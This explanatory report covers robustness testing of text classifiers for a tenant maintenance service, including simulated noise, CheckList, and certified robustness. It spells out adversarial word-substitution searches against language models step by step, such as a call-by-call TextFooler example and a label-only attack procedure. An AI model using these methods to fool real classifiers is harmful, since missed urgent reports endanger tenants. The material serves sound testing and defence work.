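For speech, an easy method is to have a synthetic voice read each message aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe it. When Ravichander and colleagues did this with Google's software, the transcripts had about 17% of the words wrong. The figure rose to 31% when three people read the questions instead. One question about the defence of the Panthers, an American football team, was transcribed as a question about "Santa's defense". The tester controls severity through the speaker, the microphone and the background noise rather than by setting an error rate. A synthetic voice in a silent room is unrealistically easy to transcribe. Accent matters too. The question-answering models did best with a synthetic American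 voice, which the recogniser had been tuned for, and worst with a British one.

Scanning a document can turn a letter into a character of similar shape. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) imitates these errors by changing "like" to "l1ke" and "cat" to "ca+", and lets the user set how much of the text to alter. Printing a message, photographing it badly and running text recognition on the photo would produce more realistic errors but take more work. Neither method is worth using for the maintenance service unless tenants send photographs of letters, because errors like "l1ke" would not show how well the service handles typed messages.

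Back-translation through German is again the easy way to imitate translated input. It changed 29% of the words in Ravichander and colleagues' questions, compared with 43% when they translated questions that human translators had put into other languages. How much translation hurts performance depends mainly on the language. Their question-answering models handled questions translated from German fairly well but did much worse with those translated from Thai and Arabic. A company with Polish-speaking and Arabic-speaking tenants should report results for each language separately.

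### Artificial errors and real ones

Almost all the methods above imitate real errors, and older experiments show how misleading these imitations can be. Those experiments used models that are long out of date, but the problem comes from how the researchers made the errors, so it also affects tests of newer models.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) describes tests of software that translated French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks into English after spelling errors had been added. In one version, the researchers swapped two letters in every word of at least four letters. In another, they replaced one letter in every word with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural errors, they collected mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then replaced each word that had a recorded mistake with one of those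 mistakes. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. On the German transcripts, the score of a system called Nematus fell from 34.2 on clean text to 3.4 with swapped letters, 0.6 with keyboard errors and 10.7 with natural errors.

The natural errors affected only about 40% of the German words, while the keyboard errors affected all of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that natural errors are milder, because the kind of error and the number of words affected both varied.

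Their training experiment gives better evidence. A French model trained on text with keyboard errors scored 38.9 on new text with keyboard errors but only 16.9 on text with natural errors, where a model trained on clean text alone scored 17.4. Training on keyboard errors therefore helped with those errors but not with natural ones. The researchers also examined about 40 natural German errors and found that roughly a third were phonetic ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and another third were missing letters, neither of which their error generators produced.

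*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reached a different result on the same benchmark, with a newer model design. Training on artificial errors helped with natural misspellings, especially in text with many of them. So artificial errors can sometimes stand in for real ones, but a tester would need to check this on at least a small set of real messages.

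Ravichander and colleagues ran that kind of check for three input channels. They had RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, answer questions from a given passage, and scored its answers out of 100 by how well their words matched the right answers. It scored 84.4 on clean questions.

| Input channel | Score with artificial errors | Score with real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Speech recognition | 81.4 | 73.6 |
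| Machine translation (German) | 80.9 | 82.1 |

With real errors, speech was the main problem and keyboards a minor one, but a tester with only the artificial errors would have concluded the opposite. The artificial keyboard errors overstated the problem because the generator altered about a quarter of the words, while people who retyped the questions mistyped about 7% of the words. Even 7% may be too high for ordinary use, because those people could not see what they were typing and so could not correct it. On the other hand, they had the correct spelling in front of them, which a tenant would not.

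### Deciding what should happen to the answer

A changed message can serve as a test only after the tester decides what the service should do with it. CheckList, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, uses the invariance and directional tests described earlier, along with minimum functionality tests, which are simple cases with known answers. The tester draws a table with the three test types as columns and the abilities the task needs as rows, then tries to fill each cell. One row covers resistance to typos and irrelevant text, and others cover abilities such as handling negation, vocabulary, names and the order of events.

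For the maintenance service, the cell for order of events and minimum functionality might contain "Water was coming through the ceiling last week, but it's fixed now", with the label "not urgent". In 2019, the three commercial sentiment services failed between 37% and 42% of the time on similar sentences, such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it". Adding misspellings to test sentences would not have revealed this weakness.

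Templates are a quick way to create such cases. Ten appliances and eight faults in "The {appliance} is {fault}" give 80 messages, although someone has to remove the absurd ones. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 18 people with some NLP experience spent two hours testing a model. Participants without CheckList found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, compared with 5.5 for those given its list of abilities and 6.2 for those who also had templates. CheckList also helped Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its service extensively. In about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests and discovered many bugs it hadn't known about.

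Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, the software engineer's term for checking a relation between outputs. Write $f(x)$ for the service's label for message $x$, and $T(x)$ for the message after a typo. The invariance relation is $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. Other relations can involve several messages. If $a$ and $b$ are two reports and $a+b$ is a single message containing both, then

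$$f(a+b) = \text{urgent} \quad \text{whenever } f(a) = \text{urgent or } f(b) = \text{urgent}.$$

Nobody has to label $a$ or $b$, so the company can run this on its entire archive. A failure would expose a real danger, namely that a tenant who mentions a squeaky door alongside a gas leak doesn't get an engineer. (The tester should leave out pairs in which one message cancels the other, such as "ignore my last message".)

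The failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In their invariance tests of sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. A tester can't apply that rule to an API that returns only labels, and counting every label change would probably give a higher failure rate for the same service. Two testers who both report "5% failures under typos" may therefore have counted different things.

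### What the toolkits generate

Testers don't have to write all this software themselves. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, released a toolkit that brings together four kinds of test:

- subpopulations, which are existing inputs with something in common, such as short reviews
- transformations, such as typos or synonyms
- adversarial attacks
- evaluation sets, which testers either write themselves or take from published data.

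Goel and colleagues suggest starting with easy, broad and generic tests, then moving to harder and more specific ones, while keeping the old tests to catch any later decline.

The researchers tried the toolkit in a three-hour video session with a member of the team behind Einstein, Salesforce's commercial sentiment service. One of them ran the tests on an ordinary laptop, with black-box access to the model and the Einstein team's own evaluation data. The Einstein team was mainly worried about bias, so the researchers first tested messages that contained words for race, gender or religion, and performance did not drop. They then grouped messages by topic, and performance on some topics was up to 18% worse. Performance fell by 6% under four transformations that imitated typing errors and paraphrase, and by 5% on a public dataset from another source. In all, the researchers tested 172 subpopulations,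 and performance was significantly worse on 12.

The largest loss came from unaltered messages, so a company that tested only typos would have missed it. This is a good reason to compare heating messages with plumbing messages before altering either. However, the case study involved only one participant, and six of the paper's nine authors worked at Salesforce. Among 172 groups, a few will also look bad by chance, particularly if some groups are small.

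TextFlint offers 20 general transformations and 60 for particular tasks, covering 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Gui and colleagues used it to show how little a general change can reveal. They tested ten systems that find names in text. Joining several sentences into one text lowered the average score from 91.1 to 89.5 out of 100, while replacing the names with names of another category lowered it to 44.3. In restaurant reviews, they reversed the opinion of the item in question, so that "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" became "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". Average accuracy at judging the opinion of that item fell from 87% to 31%. No general toolkit will supply the equivalent for the maintenance service, which would be a message with two faults in which only the serious one changes.

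### Ordinary noise and current models

Typos still lower the accuracy of larger and newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on standard benchmarks. In its standard mode, the model averaged 90.8% on clean questions and lost 9.3 percentage points when the questions contained keyboard errors. GPT-4o, from 2024, had lost 8.0 points, but its figures come from samples of only 100 questions, so small differences between the two models mean little. When GPT-5.4 spent more effort on reasoning before it answered, it lost 14.7 points, so these results give no sign that a reasoning mode protects a service from typos. The paper suggests that the damaged words cause mistakes early in the reasoning that later steps build on.

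Sorting short messages seems to be less fragile than solving problems. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on text with errors in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. At 10%, the instruction-tuned Qwen models hardly changed at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on multiple-choice reading questions. On school mathematics they fell from about 40 to 27 at the highest rate. (Few real messages have errors in 70% of their words.)

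The closest match to the maintenance service is *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on sorting short requests by what the user wanted. Swapping two neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points among the 28 models that were already reasonably accurate. The effect of typos varied much more between models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a company that chose on clean accuracy would have picked the more fragile of the two. The experiment used 500 requests and only one random set of errors, so the exact ratio could easily change in a second run.

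Results for typos also vary by dataset. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell steadily as typos increased. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, showed no clear pattern, probably because the questions were so hard that spelling made little difference. Testers should therefore be wary of applying someone else's typo results to their own service, even if the model is the same.

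*GLARE* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and found that rewording and misspelling caused few problems. A version of Google's Gemma 2 model trained for the task gave the same query for differently worded versions of a question in 744 of 791 tests (94.1%). Synonyms did not lower its rate of correct queries, and spelling errors lowered it only to 98.9% of its usual level. The system handles a narrow range of questions, so this is weak evidence about open-ended messages from tenants.

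Noise can also make a confidence threshold unreliable without much effect on the average score. Many services act on a model's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the message to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested such thresholds on short messages with typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, swapped words, and missing punctuation or accents. For every system tested, thresholds chosen on clean text met a 95% target on other clean messages but missed it on noisy ones. If the maintenance service refers doubtful messages to staff, the company should set its threshold using messages with realistic errors. This should cost little, since the 19,000 API calls in the experiment cost 31 US cents in total.

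### A public list or a fitted one

A fixed public list of input changes lets people compare results across services and over time. The finding about the two Qwen models depended on giving every model the same errors. A public list also prevents a supplier from leaving out changes that its service handles badly.

But suppliers can train their models on a public list of changes. *Jais 3* describes training on misspelled and run-together questions. This is good practice and should help real users, but a high score on the kinds of error used in training may reflect that training more than general robustness, as it did for Belinkov and Bisk's French model. A fixed list also fixes the amount of each change, and the keyboard results in *NoiseQA* show that the wrong amount can make a minor problem look like the main one.

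A list fitted to the service avoids most of this, but it takes more work to make and outsiders can't easily judge it. If the company designs its own test and reports that its service passed, readers can't tell how demanding the list was unless the company publishes the changes, the amount of each, and the reasons for both.

A fitted list still allows comparison, as long as everyone uses the same one. A company choosing between three suppliers can run its own fitted list on all three and get a fair and relevant comparison. It needs a public list only to compare its results with those of other organisations. A reasonable plan is to use the fitted list to decide whether the service is good enough, and to add a few standard changes, such as neighbouring-key typos and missing punctuation, keeping the tool that generates them and the amount of change the same from year to year. The two results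 should stay separate, since averaging them would let a high score on an easy public test hide a failure on quoted email threads.

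## Searching for the input changes that cause errors

Unlike the methods described so far, an adversarial search uses the service's answer to each change to choose the next one. This lets it find rare errors, such as the cases Xu and colleagues studied in which changing a single word flips the answer.

### The four parts of a search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divided such searches into four parts and released a software library that lets testers combine them. For the maintenance service, the parts would be:

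- The goal, which defines success. For a classifier it is usually any wrong label. The company might search only for urgent messages that come back "not urgent", because that is the more dangerous error.
- The transformation, which generates possible changes. It might swap two letters, delete a word or replace a word with a synonym.
- The constraints, which rule out unsuitable changes. They might limit the share of words that can change, or require a new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.
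- The search method, which decides which versions to send to the service, and in what order.

The library came with 16 published attacks, many of which share parts. A tester can replace one of an attack's four parts and keep the rest, for example by giving an attack on classifiers a new goal so that it works on a translation system. A later survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), classifies attacks by the same four parts.

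Very small changes can cause errors. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

### A word-substitution search, call by call

That example came from TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It first finds the words that most affect the model's prediction, then replaces them one at a time with synonyms. It needs the model's confidence scores as well as its labels.

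Suppose the maintenance service returns its "urgent" score and uses a threshold of 0.5. The tester starts with the sentence "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling." The steps below are TextFooler's, but the scores are invented.

| Calls | What the tester sends | "Urgent" score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original message | 0.91 |
| 2–8 | The message with each of its seven words deleted in turn | 0.55 without "water", 0.62 without "ceiling", at least 0.80 for the rest |
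| 9–11 | "Liquid", "fluid" or "moisture" in place of "water" | 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 |
| 12–13 | The "moisture" version with "roof" or "rafters" in place of "ceiling" | 0.47, 0.44 |

A word's importance is how far the score falls when the tester deletes it, which is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36 for "water" and 0.29 for "ceiling". If the deletion changes the label, the tester also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler then drops common words such as "is" and "the" from the ranking, although it has already called the service to score them.

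For "water", the software looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a set of word embeddings designed for finding synonyms. It discards any that are the wrong part of speech or that make the sentence too different, according to a separate model that compares sentences. These checks run on the tester's computer and make no calls to the service. Three candidates remain and none changes the label, so the search keeps the one with the lowest score, "moisture", and moves on to "ceiling".

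Replacing "ceiling" with either "roof" or "rafters" brings the score below 0.5. TextFooler picks "roof" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even though "rafters" gives a lower score. The search ends after 13 calls with "Moisture is coming through the kitchen roof", which the service labels "not urgent". It is debatable whether that message still deserves an engineer tonight, so a person has to decide before the tester counts an error.

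Trying every combination would take far longer. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of altered versions of a text with $W$ replaceable words and $T$ substitutes for each as

$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

A text in which four words have three possible substitutes each has only 255 altered versions, but one in which twenty words have ten substitutes each has about $7 \times 10^{20}$. TextFooler avoids testing every version by never reconsidering a word, so it may miss a combination that would have caused an error.

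Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with movie reviews that averaged 20 words. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. TextFooler changed about 17% of the words and called the model an average of 166 times per review. Most of the drop in accuracy came from how the words to replace were chosen, because replacing the same share of words at random lowered accuracy only to 68.3%.

The calls can be cheap. Searching 1,000 messages at 166 calls each would cost about $2.70 at the price per call in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Long texts cost more because they need more calls. News articles averaging 885 words took about 4,400 calls each.

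### What has to match before two results are comparable

Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs that the search can change into ones the service answers wrongly. This rate depends on the search as much as on the service. Yoo and colleagues ran the same search method on the same BERT model and the same movie reviews, changing only the source of the synonyms and the checks on them. The success rate was 21.8% with substitutes from word embeddings, 65.8% with WordNet, an English lexical database, and 81.2% with HowNet, a Chinese and English one. If two suppliers reported the first and last of these figures, a customer might conclude that one service was almost four times as fragile as the other.

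Changing a single constraint can also affect the results. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the search needed fewer calls to the model. The altered reviews were also less similar to the originals, so some of the extra errors may not be valid. Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including the one on TextFooler, for comparing search methods without holding the constraints constant.

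The search also depends on how much access the tester has to the model. A tester with the model's weights can calculate gradients. A tester with confidence scores can see that "moisture" has lowered the model's confidence in the "urgent" label, even if the label stays the same. A tester with labels alone might get "urgent" for each of the first twelve altered versions of a message, and couldn't tell which alteration came closest to changing the label.

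Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe how a label-only search gets around this. It starts with a large change and then makes it smaller:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label is wrong.
2. Put some of the original words back, provided that the label stays wrong.
3. Pick one of the words that are still changed and propose a different synonym for it.
4. Estimate how promising the proposal is, from how often changes at that position have appeared in wrong answers so far and how close and fluent the new text is.
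5. Usually send the promising proposals and skip the rest, but sometimes send a less promising one so that the search doesn't get stuck.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the calls run out.

With only 50 calls per movie review, the label-only methods fooled BERT on about 91% of the reviews, compared with 13.69% for TextFooler, which had access to BERT's scores. The methods search differently, so this gap doesn't show that scores are useless. TextFooler spends about 20 of the 50 calls ranking the words and then makes one cautious change at a time, while the label-only methods begin by changing much of the text. Their higher success rate also partly reflects looser rules about what counts as the same review. An older label-only method still had 31% of the words changed at the end, compared with 14% for LBA, a newer one. Even when LBA was allowed 100 calls per review, people gave its altered reviews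 their original label only about 70% of the time.

The query budget can change a result just as much. TextFooler's success rate in the same experiment rose from 13.69% to 51.87% with 100 calls and to 73.24% with 150. A customer therefore learns little from a success rate reported without its budget, and success rates at several budgets are better still. Testers also need to count calls in the same way. Guo and colleagues include the calls used to find a starting point, while Yoo and colleagues average only over successful searches, which leaves out the calls made in unsuccessful ones.

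The right search method depends on how many calls to the service the company can make and how long the text is. Beam search keeps several partly altered versions of the text at each step instead of one, so it can recover from a poor early choice. Its number of calls grows with the square of the text's length, while that of a TextFooler-style ranking search grows in proportion to length. On long restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with substitute words from HowNet, a ranking search made BERT misclassify 91.9% of the texts, using 364 calls per success. Beam search reached 95.6% but needed 19,810 calls. On short movie reviews, the ranking search reached 53.6% with 59 calls, and beam search reached 81.2% with 632. Most repair requests are short, so beam search would be a reasonable choice for the company.

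A tester must also decide when to stop a search. TextFooler stops at the first wrong label, while LBA uses its whole budget to bring the altered text closer to the original. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) stops at a wrong label or after a maximum number of rounds.

LEAP uses a "swarm" of altered versions of a text. In each round, it can replace words in a version with words from that version's best form so far or from the best version in the swarm, where "best" means closest to causing a model error. LEAP gives the versions varied starting speeds, mostly small with a few very large ones, so that the search also covers texts far from the original. Across three models and three datasets, its average success rate was 79.1%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier swarm method. Because a swarm search relies on random numbers, a second run can find errors that the first missed. Reports of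 such results should therefore state the number of runs and the maximum number of rounds.

The tester can search afresh on each service or reuse texts that fooled another model. Reuse is quicker, but it can miss most of the errors that a fresh search would find. Jin and colleagues gave BERT long film reviews that had fooled two older models, and it correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled one and 87.9% of those that had fooled the other. A fresh search on reviews from the same dataset cut BERT's accuracy to 13.6%. Reused texts fooled BERT more often when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with accuracy of 59% to 68%.

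Newer methods use other models to prepare better candidate texts. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports that this works with as few as five calls per text to the service under test. Adding texts prepared on other models to a test therefore takes few extra calls, but a service that handles them correctly could still fail on texts found by a new search.

A useful description of a test of the maintenance service might read, "We could see the scores for the 'urgent' label. We made at most 100 calls per message, counting every call, and replaced at most two words, using only the attached list. We ran a new beam search on each service and stopped at the first wrong label." Another tester could then run the same search on a competing product and compare the two success rates fairly.

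### Why gradient methods don't carry over to text

The two gradient methods named in the ISO/IEC draft, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent, work well on images. The first calculates how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the error larger:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

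Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ a measure of the model's error, $\nabla_x L$ its gradient and $\epsilon$ the size of the change. Projected Gradient Descent repeats this in smaller steps. It moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it too far from the original.

The formula is difficult to apply to text, even for a supplier that has the gradients, which an API customer lacks. It adds a small amount to every number in the input, but a message consists of words. The supplier can apply it to the embeddings instead, but the result usually will not match the embedding of any real word. The nearest word may be the original, in which case nothing changes, or a word with an unrelated meaning.

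Gradients can still help a tester choose a replacement word, but computing them requires the model's weights. HotFlip, one of the attacks in TextAttack, uses gradients to estimate which word in the vocabulary would raise the model's error the most. The replacement is always a real word, so the tester can submit the altered text to the service in the normal way.

Customers can often search just as well without gradients. Yoo and colleagues compared ways of ranking words by importance, and methods that only deleted or masked each word matched or beat gradients in 12 of 15 scenarios. The main drawback was extra calls. On the Yelp reviews with WordNet substitutes, ranking by deletion took 238 calls per success, compared with 94 for ranking by gradient.

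A customer can therefore keep the draft's basic measure, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change, but replace the technique. The maximum could be "two words replaced from this list" instead of a distance, and the customer could search for errors within that limit by calling the API.

### When a search finds nothing

An adversarial text that a person has checked proves that the service makes that error, but a failed search proves much less, since another search might have succeeded. The ISO/IEC draft similarly calls methods that estimate the chance of a failure by sampling "not sound", meaning that they offer no guarantee, but notes that they can produce counterexamples.

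The comparison by Yoo and colleagues suggests how much a search can miss. On BERT and the short movie reviews, a TextFooler-style ranking with HowNet substitutes succeeded on 53.6% of the texts, leaving 46.4% that looked robust. A swarm search with the same permitted changes succeeded on 82.4%. It must therefore have succeeded on at least 62% of the texts that had looked robust, or 28.8% of all the texts. The share that these changes can break could be higher, because 82.4% is only the best that these searches achieved.

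Defences make this problem worse, because they can make a particular search fail without removing the errors. Suppose the maintenance service starts rounding its scores to one decimal place. Many deletions would then appear to have no effect, and a TextFooler-style search might stop early. The service would look more robust, but its labels would be unchanged, and a label-only search would find the same errors as before.

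An adaptive attack is a search designed to defeat a specific defence. Researchers in image recognition began to insist on adaptive attacks in the late 2010s, after a series of published defences withstood standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones. For the maintenance service, the obvious defence is the spelling corrector. A standard search that scrambles letters would find few errors, because the corrector turns "cieling" back into "ceiling". An adaptive tester would try misspellings that are themselves words, such as "leek" for "leak", which a simple corrector does not change.

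Training a model on adversarial texts from one attack can similarly leave it vulnerable to others. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment model on texts from DeepWordBug, an attack that alters letters. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 23.46% to 44.74%, but accuracy under TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms, rose only from 2.23% to 13.42%. A supplier that trained and tested with DeepWordBug alone could truthfully report that it had nearly doubled accuracy under attack, while its customers remained exposed to synonym attacks. Training on TextFooler texts raised accuracy under TextFooler to 29.63%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 77.30% to 61.85%.

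More recently, *SEP-Attack* tested a model protected by the SHIELD defence and succeeded on 97.9% of long film reviews. A customer told that a service has a defence should ask which searches the supplier ran after adding it, and whether any of them took the defence into account.

### Searches on recent language models

Most of the figures above come from BERT and older models. Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended these searches to large language models used as classifiers, though not to the newest ones.

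Guo and colleagues tried their label-only search on three such models, with 50 calls per short movie review. The altered reviews differed from the originals in 11% of their words for Vicuna, 15% for LLaMA 2 and 20% for a model from OpenAI. By this measure, the OpenAI model was the hardest to fool with small changes. The paper calls it GPT-4o, but the version listed is GPT-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech variant, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o. *SEP-Attack* also tested the language models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 on news topics and Yelp reviews.

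*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a language model to write the altered texts instead of a list of synonyms. A second model checks whether each new text is similar enough to the original, and the search revises texts that fail to fool the target, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B. Many attempts succeeded early, even without any revision, which suggests that a tester can get useful results from a single rewrite per message. This method can produce much more natural changes than word-by-word replacement, but it depends heavily on the model that checks similarity. The paper recommends GPT-4o for this check. If GPT-4o is also the target, the same model whose reading is being tested judges whether the meaning has stayed the same.

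None of the models in these three papers is newer than early 2025. GPT-5.4 performs worse when its input contains keyboard errors, which shows that newer models still have weaknesses to search for. It doesn't show how often a search would succeed, so a company that uses a 2026 model has to run its own search to find out.

### Proofs that cover every permitted change

For some models, a tester can prove that no permitted change will alter the label, without trying the changes one by one. The simplest case is a linear model, which gives each word a score and adds the scores up. Suppose a total above 0 means "urgent", and a message has three words that an attacker may replace:

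| Word | Its score | Lowest score among its permitted substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| "water" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "pouring" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "ceiling" | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The original total is 1.9. Since each word adds to the total independently, the worst case is the sum of the three lowest scores:

$$0.5 + 0.1 + (-0.2) = 0.4.$$

This is still above 0, so no combination of permitted substitutes can change the label. If each word had ten substitutes, there would be 1,330 altered messages, and the proof would cover them all using 33 word scores. A search that tried 1,000 of them without changing the label would leave 330 untested.

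In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so the tester can't add up the lowest scores. Interval bounds extend this method to neural networks, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) applied them to word substitution. For each number in a word's embedding, the tester records the lowest and highest value among the word and its permitted substitutes. The software then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce from those ranges. If the lowest possible "urgent" score is above the threshold, no permitted substitution can change the label.

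However, the calculated ranges can become much wider than the true ranges. Suppose a value $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and a later layer calculates $a - a$. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $a$ as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. In a network with many layers, this extra width can accumulate until the final range includes both labels and the proof is inconclusive. For this reason, Jia and colleagues also used the bounds during training, to produce models whose ranges stay narrow. A supplier can do this with its own model, but it can't expect the method to work well on a large model that someone else trained in the ordinary way.

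Randomised smoothing doesn't require access to the network's internals. SAFER, a method from 2020, applies it to word substitution. The service labels many copies of a message, in which words have been replaced with random choices from each word's fixed list, and returns the most common label. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words' lists largely overlap, so the service would label mostly the same copies as before, which limits how much the vote can change.

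Suppose 92% of the copies are labelled "urgent", and the lists for any word and its permitted substitute share 90% of their entries. If the attacker replaces $k$ words, the new share of "urgent" votes is at least

$$0.92 - (1 - 0.9^k).$$

For two words this gives 0.73, which is above one half, so the label is safe. For ten words it gives 0.27, which is too low for the tester to conclude anything. In practice the tester estimates the 92% from a sample of copies and has to allow for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

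Smoothing needs only the labels that a service returns, so an API customer could build it around a supplier's service. But the guarantee then applies to the vote, not the supplier's original service. If each vote uses 1,000 copies, every message from a tenant will need 1,000 calls. The random replacements may also make answers to ordinary messages worse.

Both methods' proofs cover only the permitted changes. A proof about synonyms doesn't cover a typo, an extra sentence or a reworded message, and if the synonym list wrongly treats "leak" and "drip" as equivalent, the proof will guarantee the wrong behaviour. An interval proof also covers only the model, so a spelling corrector in front of it could still change the message in a way the proof doesn't cover. ISO/IEC note that formal methods can have trouble scaling. Global guarantees, which hold for all possible inputs instead of variations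 of one, are easier to define where each individual input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions, than for free text.

If a supplier can run both a search and a proof on the same set of permitted changes, the results give upper and lower limits on the model's worst-case accuracy. Suppose the model labels 940 of 1,000 original messages correctly. The search finds valid errors for 240 of those, so at most 700 can be correct in every permitted version. The proof confirms that 450 are. The worst-case accuracy is therefore between 45% and 70%, and the supplier can narrow that range by searching longer or calculating tighter bounds for the 250 undecided messages.

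## Checking that a changed input still has the same correct answer

If a change to a message alters its correct label, an invariance test will wrongly fail a service that gives the new label. Suppose a search takes the urgent message "Water is pouring from the tap and won't stop" and replaces "pouring" with "dripping". The service now answers "not urgent", which is correct, but the test counts it as a failure because the answer changed.

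Other changes leave no right answer. Someone whose hands are one key too far to the right would type the message about the kitchen ceiling as "Esyrt od vp,omh yjtpihj yjr loyvjrm vro;omh". People do make this slip, but the staff couldn't read the result, so the tester has no correct label to check against. A typo can also leave a message readable but ambiguous. "There are sarks on the hob" is one letter away from both "sparks", which are urgent, and "marks", which are not.

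### How many altered texts are invalid

Synonym searches produce many invalid texts. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two of these searches, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered reviews that had fooled a model and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, but the researchers wanted at least 4. In one of TextFooler's texts, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, but most readers would probably also label the altered text negative.

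The researchers then made the checks much stricter, and the average rating rose to about 4. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short movie reviews, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Strict checks also block harmless substitutions, so the drop doesn't prove that nearly all the original successes were invalid. For each dataset, the share of reviews with a valid error probably lies between the two figures.

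A text can also change in meaning and still deserve the same label. A classifier only has to get the label right, so it makes sense to ask people for the label directly, as Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* Each of their 378 participants read five unaltered reviews and five that an attack had altered, without knowing which were which. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews. They gave a different label to the other 28%, but also to 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

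Results differed widely across the nine attacks in that study. For two that use a language model to suggest replacement words, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered text. TextFooler therefore did badly when people judged meaning but well when they judged labels, so a tester has to decide which of the two matters. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) is more critical of attacks in general, reporting that texts from most of them were often unnatural and did not properly keep the original label.

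*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a public robustness test built from standard language tasks. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the claim in its abstract that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Software removed most of the texts before any person saw them, because they failed to fool two further models or changed more than 15% of the words. The table shows what happened to successful attacks on the sentiment task.

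| What happened to the altered texts | Typos (TextBugger) | Synonyms (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| Software removed them because they didn't fool the other models | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Software removed them because too many words had changed | 22.4% | 11.1% |
| People disagreed about the label | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| People agreed on a different label | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Remained in the test | 10.0% | 9.4% |

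A text that fools one model but not two others may still be valid. Of the texts that people read, they rejected about 22% of those with typos and 63% of those with synonyms. These figures may not apply to altered texts in general, because a text that fools three models is more likely than most to have changed its meaning.

Ordinary noise is much less likely to make a question invalid. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked exam-style questions after adding typos, splitting or merging words, or deleting common words. They called a change valid if it kept the expected answer the same and removed nothing needed to work it out. GPT-5, acting as judge, found five invalid questions among 2,400. Splitting "greater than" had damaged the logic of some questions, and deleting "of" or "to" had made some quantities ambiguous.

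The 0.2% rate is probably too low. Three experts also judged a smaller sample, and their raw agreement was 89.2%. When two experts disagreed, one of them had marked the question as damaged, so the experts must have done this far more often than GPT-5 did. A few percent seems a safer guess for this kind of noise.

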